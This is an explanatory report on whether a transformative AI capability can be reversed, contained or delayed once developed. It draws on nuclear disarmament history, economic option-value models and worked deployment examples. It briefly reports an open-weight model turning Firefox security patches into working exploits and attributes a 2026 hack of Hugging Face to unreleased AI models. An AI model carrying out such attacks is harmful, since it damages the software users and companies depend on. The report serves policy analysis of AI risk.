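# Whether a transformative AI capability can be reversed or contained once someone has developed it

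## What an AI capability is made of, and who holds one

An AI capability is something an AI system can reliably do at a stated level, such as finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. When one company or state develops a major new capability, everyone else has reason to ask whether anyone can reverse it, whether the first holder can keep it from others, and whether governments can respond before it spreads. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 raise these questions, as nuclear and biological weapons did before them. The answers depend a good deal on what a capability physically consists of, because its parts range from files that fit on a disk to equipment that fills a building.

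### The parts of a capability

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm sets the weights during training by adjusting them whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples.

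When training ends, a model's weights amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, treats access to that file as "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state could erase years of another country's lead by stealing such a file. Nevo and colleagues, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), say more cautiously that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. Their caution is warranted, because the thief gets the model only as it stood on the day of the theft. The thief would still need chips to run it and everything else described below to build its successor.

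Compute is the computing power used to train a model and then to run it, which engineers call inference. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through its hardware because chips are physical objects that governments can count and sellers can withhold, whereas people can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models without losing anything. Developers can buy chips or rent time on them, and in 2024 most of them rented. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market.

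Training a model takes far more compute than using it once, but models are used so often that inference accounts for most AI compute overall. The compute a holder has therefore determines how much they can use a capability. Someone with the weights and a few chips can run a few copies of a model, if it fits on them, while someone with a data centre can run a great many at once.

Raw data is easier to get. Much of it comes from the public internet, and anyone who has a dataset can copy it. Cleaning and filtering it takes work, and developers can pay people to label examples or grade a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the labelling market in 2023. Developers also make synthetic data, often with other models, which reduces the need for human labour.

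The training recipe covers the network's design, the choice and order of the data, and the training methods. Training has two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to an enormous amount of text, images or sound and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs such as correct mathematics or a working program. A written recipe is as easy to copy as the weights, so companies guard it closely. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

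Better algorithms can also substitute for compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

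Ordinary software surrounds the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some of this software, known as scaffolding, lets a model plan ahead, pursue a goal and act on other computers. Other components block harmful requests. A competent programmer can write, buy or copy such software. It can change what a given set of weights can do, so two holders of the same weights may not have quite the same capability.

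The last component is the skilled staff who put the others together. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, shows what they contribute, because its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A company can hire such people away from a rival but cannot copy them, and some of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is never fully written down and which newcomers learn by doing the work. This may be changing. McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the research into algorithms. To the extent that it does, some of the know-how that only people have now will be stored in the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the weights will obtain it too.

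### Kinds of model and their holders

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label when better ones appear. Lawmakers have often used training compute as a substitute because it is easier to measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that such a threshold can be a very poor way to identify frontier models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that "most" models is not all of them, and that the very strongest may well have used more. Both can be right, because the threshold may still catch the largest training runs while missing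 models that were at the frontier when they appeared.

Models also differ in who can access the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or trusts, and customers send it requests through a website or programming interface. Its developer can watch how people use it, refuse some requests, or withdraw the service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model loses these abilities once someone first downloads it.

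Karnofsky's 2016 essay for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. The definition concerns effects on society and leaves open what kind of system would produce them. Karnofsky meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which describe a machine's abilities. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, so it is worth taking literally. A capability is transformative if it could produce change on the scale of the industrial revolution, alone or combined with other capabilities. Making a profit or solving a famous problem is not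 enough to qualify. Nobody can establish that a capability is transformative from a test score on the day training ends.

The most capable models belong to a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They hold the weights, the recipes and the staff, though not always the chips. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of strong models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows these trailing the best closed models by some months on the measurements it collects. The people and organisations that download the published models also hold the capability, and no one has a full list of them. They need only the weights and enough compute to run them, not the recipe or a research staff.

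Private industry owns most AI compute and trains the leading models, but governments have power over the components. They subsidise chip factories and build public computing centres, and since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. States are also the most capable potential thieves of model weights. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, indicating that even heavy spending on security may not keep a determined state from stealing a company's weights.

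As of early December 2026, the public can use models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their makers have stronger unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described both companies' internal models as far more powerful than the public ones. Anthropic has since published charts with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). One internal model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Lifland (2026),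 in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares the difference to the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Progress has also sped up. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's base models predict text, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

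The gap between internal and public models may well widen. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a public release requires a great deal of work on safeguards, interfaces, legal questions and abilities such as slide design, none of which helps the company build its next model. As progress speeds up, that delay sets the company back further, and the revenue from today's model matters less. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, but the people Mills interviewed described an ongoing debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A capability can thus exist for months before anyone outside the company can test for it.

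### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of this subject tend to merge three claims: that nobody can undo a capability once someone has developed it, that it will spread from its first holder to others (diffusion), and that institutions are too slow to respond. Each can be true while another is false, and they call for different measures. A ban on chip exports, for example, may slow diffusion, but it doesn't help a legislature pass laws faster.

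The developers of the web browser Firefox publish repairs to security flaws before the corresponding update reaches users, and an attacker who studies a repair can work out the flaw behind it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned such repairs into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this capability has spread, and nobody can recall the copies. Institutions may still be able to act quickly enough to limit its use. If the developers released each update when they published the repair, just as many people would hold the capability, but an attacker would gain far less from the model, mainly a chance at machines whose owners had not yet installed the update.

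Suppose instead that a single company had the only model able to do this and kept the weights to itself. The capability would not have spread, but institutions could still be too late, because one holder is enough to cause harm. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, to AI models that had not been released. McCandlish complains that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left that incident outside the scope of regulation. To undo the capability, the company could delete its only copy of the weights in a moment, but its staff would still know how they had trained the model and would still have the chips.

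## What it means to call a capability irreversible

"Irreversible" has several meanings. If a company deleted its only copy of a model's weights but could train another, one observer could say that the company had reversed the capability and another that it had only postponed it, and both could be right. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and identifies what people apply each one to and whether they use it purely to describe or partly to evaluate.

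### Senses of the word

In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Training a model is irreversible in this sense, because nobody can gather up the heat that the chips give off, but so are everyday processes such as boiling an egg. Physicists use the word neutrally, whereas environmental scientists usually apply it to changes they consider harmful (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*).

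Doctors use "irreversible" to describe a patient's condition. *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death* reports the philosopher John Lizza's view that irreversibility depends on the state of the body, on outside factors such as the available medical technology, and on what individuals and societies decide. A stopped heart that one hospital could restart may be impossible to restart in a place without the equipment.

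Economists call an investment irreversible if the investor cannot recover its cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives advertising as an example and contrasts it with buying a bond. Office computers fall in between because they resell for much less than they cost. A company's spending on training a model is irreversible in this sense, whatever the company later does with the weights.

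Sunstein, an American legal scholar, also observes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot have the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that month. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so in this sense the word does not distinguish one act from another.

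Sunstein offers two readings of irreversibility. One comes from economics and is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other comes from environmental ethics, where an irreversible loss is the loss of something unique. People will pay only so much to save a species of tiger, but they don't regard the tigers as interchangeable with that sum of money. Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best and uniqueness fits extinction. For AI, option value is usually more helpful, because the typical decision is whether to release something whose effects nobody yet knows. Uniqueness matters when the stakes include lives or political freedom, for which compensation is a poor remedy. *Irreversible Loss* (2022) lists possible duties to future generations, along with the prudent wish to keep options open, among the reasons to avoid some such losses.

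Irreversibility is not bad in itself on either reading. Sunstein says that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. Few people would worry about a permanent ability to transcribe speech.

### A scale of cost and difficulty

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made irreversibility a principle of disarmament without agreeing on what it meant. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) tried to define it in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*. Borrowing from Sunstein, they asked how much it would cost a state to rearm and how difficult it would be, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. They rejected the dictionary definition, that an irreversible step can never be undone, because a state with the will, the resources and the knowledge can always rearm.

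The five levels in the table depend mainly on what a state does with its fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. This material is the hardest part of a bomb to acquire. Each level includes the steps of the levels listed above it.

| Level | What the state does | What it could still draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles its warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons | The warheads' intact cores |
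| 2 | Destroys the cores | Other stocks of enriched uranium and plutonium |
| 3 | Destroys those stocks and admits inspectors to all its nuclear sites | Civilian plants that can make more |
| 4 | Eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium | Reactors and the rest of its nuclear industry |
| 5 | Eliminates all nuclear facilities | Its people's knowledge and its general industry |

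How much a step toward reversal achieves depends on what the state has left. Closing a factory that makes warhead cores barely matters if the state has plenty of cores in storage, and closing an enrichment plant does little if it already has enough enriched uranium. The same is true of AI. Deleting a model's weights achieves less if the training recipe and the chips remain, and cutting off new chips achieves less if the developer already has enough.

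Undoing a step can also take much more or much less effort than taking it. Cliff and colleagues discuss a proposal by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn to push steel wire into the hollow core of a warhead through an existing narrow tube. The tangle stops the core from compressing, so the weapon cannot go off until someone removes the core, cuts it open and remanufactures it. Bunn estimated that a state could, in principle, disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. Other measures gain much less time. The steps North Korea took to disable its Yongbyon nuclear site were meant to delay a restart by about a year.

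Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on a distinction between total and adequate irreversibility from a 2018 paper for an international partnership on verifying disarmament. Total irreversibility would be a permanent guarantee, which no process can provide. States can approach adequate irreversibility by making rearmament progressively harder. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, similarly concludes that full irreversibility is technically impossible because nobody can erase the knowledge, but that states can still take steps that give others confidence.

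Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intent. Intent can change much faster. A new government may want weapons the day it takes office, and its main obstacle is then having to rebuild what its predecessors dismantled. An AI company's intentions can shift as fast, for instance after a rival's announcement, so its promise to abandon a capability is more reliable if it has also given up some of the means to rebuild it.

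### A working definition

The disarmament scale measures how hard it is to regain a capability that a state has given up. For AI, the difficulty of giving up the capability also matters, since thousands of people may have copies of a published model. A capability is therefore irreversible for certain people, over a certain period, to the extent that they cannot eliminate it and keep it eliminated through sacrifices they are able and willing to make.

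Whether a capability is irreversible depends partly on who is trying to reverse it, because a developer, a government and a group of governments have different powers. A single company can switch off its own model but not a competitor's. It also depends on what would be lost in reversing it, which includes more than money. A government might be able to seize every large computer in the country but decide that the loss of liberty and medical research would be far too great.

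The period matters just as much, and writers often leave it out. Of the 91 environmental papers that Buhr and colleagues examined closely, about three quarters did not define irreversibility or reversibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls a changed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. The loss of a glacier may be irreversible over a century but reversible over many millennia. Buhr and colleagues distinguish this relative irreversibility from the categorical kind, such as extinction, where no return is possible. In AI the relevant period can be very short. If nobody had a certain hacking capability for six months, software companies might have time to repair the flaws it would have exploited.

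This report distinguishes four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Reversal means returning to a state in which no one has the capability. Containment means keeping it with those who already have it. Delay means that others get it later than they otherwise would. Disuse means that the holders keep the capability but choose not to use it. A policy meant to achieve one of these outcomes can produce another. For example, a containment policy that fails after two years has delayed the capability's spread by two years.

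### Four test cases

If a company deletes every copy of the only model with a particular capability, nobody has that capability any longer. This is a reversal, but it may last only for the months the company needs to train a replacement. The situation resembles level 1 on the disarmament scale, where the warheads are dismantled but the cores are still in storage. Destroying the training recipe and selling the chips would make it harder for the company to regain the capability, though others might develop it independently.

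Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that every copy was gone. Cliff and colleagues quote George Perkovich and James Acton, who say that inspectors could never prove that a disarmed state had kept no sensitive documents. A file of model weights is no harder to hide. But Cliff and colleagues caution against treating verification and irreversibility as the same thing. Inspectors may discover that a state is rebuilding its arsenal, and fear of discovery may deter a state from trying, but inspection alone cannot stop a state from rebuilding.

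Once a model's weights are published online, reversal would require everyone with a copy to delete it, and the model can no longer be contained. For the developer, and for any government acting alone, publication is irreversible over any period of practical interest. The difficulty comes from the number and independence of the holders, since each copy is as easy to erase as the original was. Irreversibility doesn't determine how dangerous the model will remain, because faster software updates could make attacks like those on Firefox less effective.

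If a company instead withdraws a product but keeps the model's weights, the result is disuse. Customers lose access, but the company can restore the service quickly. Similarly, a state that moves its warheads from missiles into storage can put them back in hours or days. After the withdrawal, customers still have the programs they wrote with the model, and rivals still have any outputs they used to train their own models.

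An AI capability can also be harder to withdraw than it appears. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on projects that American officials had approved without properly studying the environmental effects. Breyer reasoned that officials are much less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one that has barely begun. A developer that could still shut down an AI product would have a similar reason to keep it running if customers had rebuilt their businesses around it.

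Disarmament experts disagree about whether states that give up weapons should remain able to rebuild them at short notice. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that they should, because each state would then deter the others from cheating. States might also disarm more willingly if they knew they could rearm. The American National Academy of Sciences replied that permitted weapons work would provide cover for forbidden work, and that in a crisis states might race to rearm. AI companies face a similar trade-off. A company may shelve a model more readily if it can bring it back, but its competitors then have less reason to believe that the model will stay shelved.

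The remaining case concerns a result that others now know is possible. When an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, every competitor learned that an AI system could do such work. Deleting the system would erase neither that knowledge nor the proof. Competitors still had to develop the capability themselves, though the announcement made investing in it less risky and may have shortened the time they needed to catch up. Whether a society can eventually lose the know-how behind a technology, and so uninvent it, is a separate question.

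### Option value

These cases differ most in whether the holder keeps a choice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing how much either course is worth. If the authority preserves the forest, it can still permit logging next year, but it can't undo clearing. Arrow and Fisher showed that the authority should count this loss of choice as a cost of clearing.

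Fisher later set out three conditions for option value to arise. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one choice must be irreversible. If the uncertainty will not shrink, there is no reason to wait for more information, and if every choice is reversible, one can act now and correct any mistake later.

Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, and then treats the averages as certain, will choose the irreversible course too often. This happens because the calculation leaves out the chance to decide later with better information. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the sensible alternative as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

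A small example shows the size of the premium. Suppose that using an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 probability that the system is dangerous, in which case using it in the second period also causes harm of 80. Between the periods, everyone learns whether it is dangerous.

If the developer can withdraw the system, deploying at once is clearly best. It brings 10 in the first period. In the second there is a 0.8 probability that the system is safe and brings 10 more, and otherwise the developer withdraws it in time:

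10 + (0.8 × 10) = 18

If the developer cannot withdraw it, as with published weights, deploying at once brings both benefits but also the full risk:

10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) = 4

Waiting means giving up the first period's benefit, learning the truth, and deploying in the second period only if the system is safe:

0.8 × 10 = 8

So if deployment can't be withdrawn, waiting is worth twice as much as deploying. An adviser could easily make Henry's error here by comparing irrevocable deployment only with never deploying. Because deployment has a positive expected value of 4, the adviser would recommend it, and would approve any system with less than a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. When waiting is also an option, immediate deployment is best only if that chance is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

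In the example, the developer's best result is 18 with the ability to withdraw and 8 without it, so society should be willing to give up as much as 10 to preserve that ability. Here, that is a reason to offer a model as a service that the developer can switch off, instead of publishing the weights.

The ability to withdraw a dangerous system need not be perfectly reliable. Attempts may fail because customers resist or someone has stolen a copy. With a harm of 80, deploying now still beats waiting if withdrawal works more than about 29 per cent of the time. With a harm of 800, withdrawal would have to work about 94 per cent of the time. When a catastrophe is possible, relying on a plan to withdraw the product if something goes wrong therefore requires strong evidence that withdrawal would work.

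### Learning by using, and rivals who don't wait

The case for waiting assumes that the developer will learn whether the system is dangerous even if no one deploys it. But some dangers might appear only in use, when millions of people try things that no tester thought of. If so, a developer who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying in the second period would then have an expected value of 10 − 16 = −6, so the developer would not deploy and would get nothing. Irrevocable deployment, with an expected value of 4, becomes the better choice, although the developer learns about the dangers too late to prevent the harm.

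There may be an option between the two. Suppose the developer can deploy at a tenth of full scale, for a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible harm, and that this is enough to reveal whether the system is safe. Even if the developer could never withdraw the trial, starting small and expanding only if the system proved safe would be worth 7.6. That is 1 from the trial in the first period, plus an expected 8 from full deployment of a safe system in the second, minus an expected 1.4 for a dangerous trial that nobody can stop. This supports limited releases, provided that they really are limited. A company can offer a hosted model to a few thousand customers first, but it would learn nothing useful from what people did with a tenth of the model's published weights.

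If a rival will deploy regardless, the value of waiting depends on how the harm arises. If the rival's deployment will cause all the harm and a second deployment would add none, the first developer loses 10 by waiting and prevents nothing. If each deployment causes separate harm, waiting is still better by 4. The table leaves out the rival's benefits, which are the same in both columns.

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait |
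|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is possible | 18 | 8 |
| Withdrawal is impossible | 4 | 8 |
| Withdrawal is impossible and only use reveals the danger | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawal is impossible and a rival's deployment causes the whole harm anyway | 4 | −6 |
| Withdrawal is impossible, a rival deploys, and each deployment adds its own harm | −12 | −8 |

"Our rival will do it anyway" is an incomplete argument, because how much harm a second developer adds depends on the capability. For a recipe that anyone could use to make a weapon, the first publication may do nearly all the damage. For cyberattacks, a second capable model in circulation may well add attackers or make attacks cheaper. The argument also encourages each developer to treat its rivals' conduct as fixed, which is part of why competitors find it hard to hold back.

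The calculation so far has counted everyone's gains and losses, but a developer who would bear only part of the harm has less reason to wait. In the example with no withdrawal and no rival, a developer who keeps all the benefits but expects to bear less than 60 of the 80 in harm will deploy immediately, even though society would be better off if the developer waited.

### Adoption across an economy

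The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman developed a much fuller model of the same problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to allow disastrous misuse, and society learns about this risk over time. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology may be unable to switch back to the old one.

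In their model, society does best to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, so the risk of being stuck with it falls while more sectors come to rely on it. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can call for slower rather than faster adoption, because there will be more to lose if the technology goes wrong.

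Unregulated businesses adopt the technology too quickly when they do not bear all the damage, for the same reason as the developer in the small example. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because some sectors pose greater dangers than others. These conclusions show whether adoption should be faster or slower, but to set a timetable, a regulator would also need to know how likely a disaster was and how much damage it would do. The conclusions also depend on how society learns, because the case for a very slow start is weaker when society has to learn more from using the technology.

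### The irreversible costs of waiting

Waiting can have option value because it preserves a choice, but it also has downsides. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) object that every precaution has some downside, even abstaining. They also discuss Manson's earlier argument against treating the mere possibility of a catastrophe as reason enough to take precautions. A rule that required precautions on that basis would also forbid them, since a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe.

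Sunstein argues that irreversible losses often lie on both sides of a decision. Cutting back on fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries permanent risks of its own, and money spent on cleaner equipment can't be recovered even if the danger turns out to be small. When both sides carry irreversible losses, we can't decide what to do on the basis of irreversibility alone, and have to compare how likely and how large the losses are.

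For AI, the clearest harm from delay is lost lives. If a more capable system would lead to a cure a year earlier, the deaths during that year of waiting are as irreversible as any harm the system might do. In the worked example, the 10 given up in the first period can stand for those patients, so the calculation already includes them, but it doesn't establish how many there are. If deploying immediately would bring more than 14 in the first period instead of 10, it would be better than waiting even if the system could never be withdrawn. Sunstein's other reading of irreversibility is also relevant, since lives could be lost either way and money can't make up for them.

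This is a serious objection to a general delay, but its strength depends on how much delaying the AI system would delay treatment, which its supporters need to establish for each case. A cure has to pass through trials, manufacture and delivery to patients, so a year's delay to the AI system need not mean a year's delay to the treatment. It also matters who has to wait. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on those least able to bear it, and here it would fall on the sick.

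A developer or state that waits may also lose a lead to a rival. In the worked example, suppose a latecomer gets less than the full 10 in the second period because a rival has taken the customers. Waiting remains the better choice until the latecomer's benefit falls to 5, half the full amount. Below that, deploying immediately is better despite the risk. A lost lead is not always permanent, and one company's loss may be another's gain, with no loss to the public. But everyone is worse off if the new leader is more reckless or uses the lead to seize lasting power. Anyone who gives this as a reason to hurry should be able to explain why they expect it of the rival.

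Sunstein also reports an argument for delaying the precautions themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling, among others, held that later generations will be richer and know more, and so will be better able to deal with whatever problems arise. Better AI could strengthen that argument, for instance by helping to repair vulnerable software or develop vaccines. Sunstein answers that waiting can also take choices away from later generations. They may have far better tools than anyone has today and still be unable to recall model weights published before those tools existed.

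Much of the harm from waiting comes from assuming that a developer must release an AI system to everyone at once or not at all. A developer can give medical researchers supervised access to a system while withholding its weights and blocking it from helping with cyberattacks. Patients then lose less time, and the developer can still withdraw the system if the researchers discover that it is dangerous.

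## Whether a technology can be uninvented

Many people believe that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. The argument behind this belief could apply to any technology:

1. Knowledge, once gained, persists.
2. Knowledge is enough to rebuild the technology.
3. Sooner or later, someone will want to rebuild it.
4. Reversal is therefore impossible.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. Even if they are all true, they show only that someone will eventually try to rebuild the technology and will know how, not how long it would take or whether anyone else could stop it. If a disarmed state needed ten years to rebuild its weapons and its neighbours noticed after two, they would have eight years to respond. The premises are also open to doubt.

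### Whether knowledge persists

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the bomb could be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle would struggle to explain how they do it, and children learn to ride by trying.

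Explicit knowledge of nuclear weapons is almost certainly permanent. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, describes how much of this knowledge is public. The American government published a fairly detailed history of the atomic bomb project in 1945. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it lost, and the case drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of its guesses. Only a social catastrophe would erase material that so many libraries hold.

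Tacit knowledge can disappear, because a skill decays if nobody practises it and dies out if nobody passes it on. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost Stone Age skill of shaping flint, but they had no instructions and cannot be sure they work the stone as their ancestors did. The first premise therefore holds for written knowledge but not for all tacit knowledge. Whether that matters depends on how much a technology relies on tacit knowledge.

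### Whether knowledge is enough to rebuild

In 1942 the physicists who planned the American bomb expected the design to be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the extra work came from gaps in nuclear physics, but much of it was engineering that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

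If the only difficulty had been discovering the answers, later states with access to them should have had a much easier time. The approximate dates below come from MacKenzie.

| State | Work began | First test | What its designers had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, from a spy |
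| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet training and equipment, and shredded but legible notes |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to justify asking for 70 people and eventually needed several times that number. He later said his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design twice and ended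 up with a bomb that differed from the American one.

Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. A second American laboratory, Livermore, had access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, however, so these failures are less convincing evidence that documents alone are not enough.

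These histories are seriously limited as evidence about know-how because every programme except Livermore had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. A state's wealth and urgency also affected its speed. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the missing know-how was so important. Of the four states that built hydrogen bombs after the United States, three got there from a fission bomb faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter more for a first bomb than for later improvements.

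The other main evidence is MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best left out important physics. They considered a prediction good if the explosion's actual energy was within 25 per cent of it. Knowing when to trust the programs took judgement, which new designers acquired by working beside experienced ones and watching tests. A newcomer with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up. Two estimates put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at only about 50 and about 70.

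Factory workers also had know-how. Parts arrived with small nicks and scratches, and checking or discarding every one would have cost too much, so Livermore's designers judged which defects mattered. They handled 150 to 200 requests for these judgments a month for each weapon system.

The interviews call for caution because nearly all of those interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, and a cruder bomb demands less judgement. Self-interest is a weaker reason for caution. Some designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to keep practising. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

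MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped for perhaps two generations and nobody trained new designers, rebuilding nuclear weapons would partly require reinventing them. They did not claim that a determined state would fail. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down, and thought that intelligence agencies might detect an attempt before it succeeded. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they pointed out that American intelligence had followed even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail.

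Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos disputes the idea that the know-how would die with the designers, arguing that tacit knowledge is spread over many specialties and changes form instead of vanishing. Part of the history supports this. People who design civilian reactors also learn how neutrons behave, and engineers who make armour-piercing weapons learn to shape explosions, so those skills would survive nuclear disarmament. In *The Less Apparent Component*, Dennis gives an example of know-how changing form. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once depended on technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine and train people to use it.

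Iraq's experience suggests a limit to how far equipment can replace skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other equipment from abroad, and its scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly. They still had no finished bomb design, and a shortage of skilled people held back the whole programme, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor in 1981. Sims's argument is stronger for the separate skills than for judging how all the parts of a bomb will behave together, because the designers said they had learned this from nuclear tests, and no civilian job offers that experience.

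Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear weapons programme, but makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and lengthens the work. That seems about right for a state determined to get the bomb. The delay still matters, because the extra years give other governments time to act.

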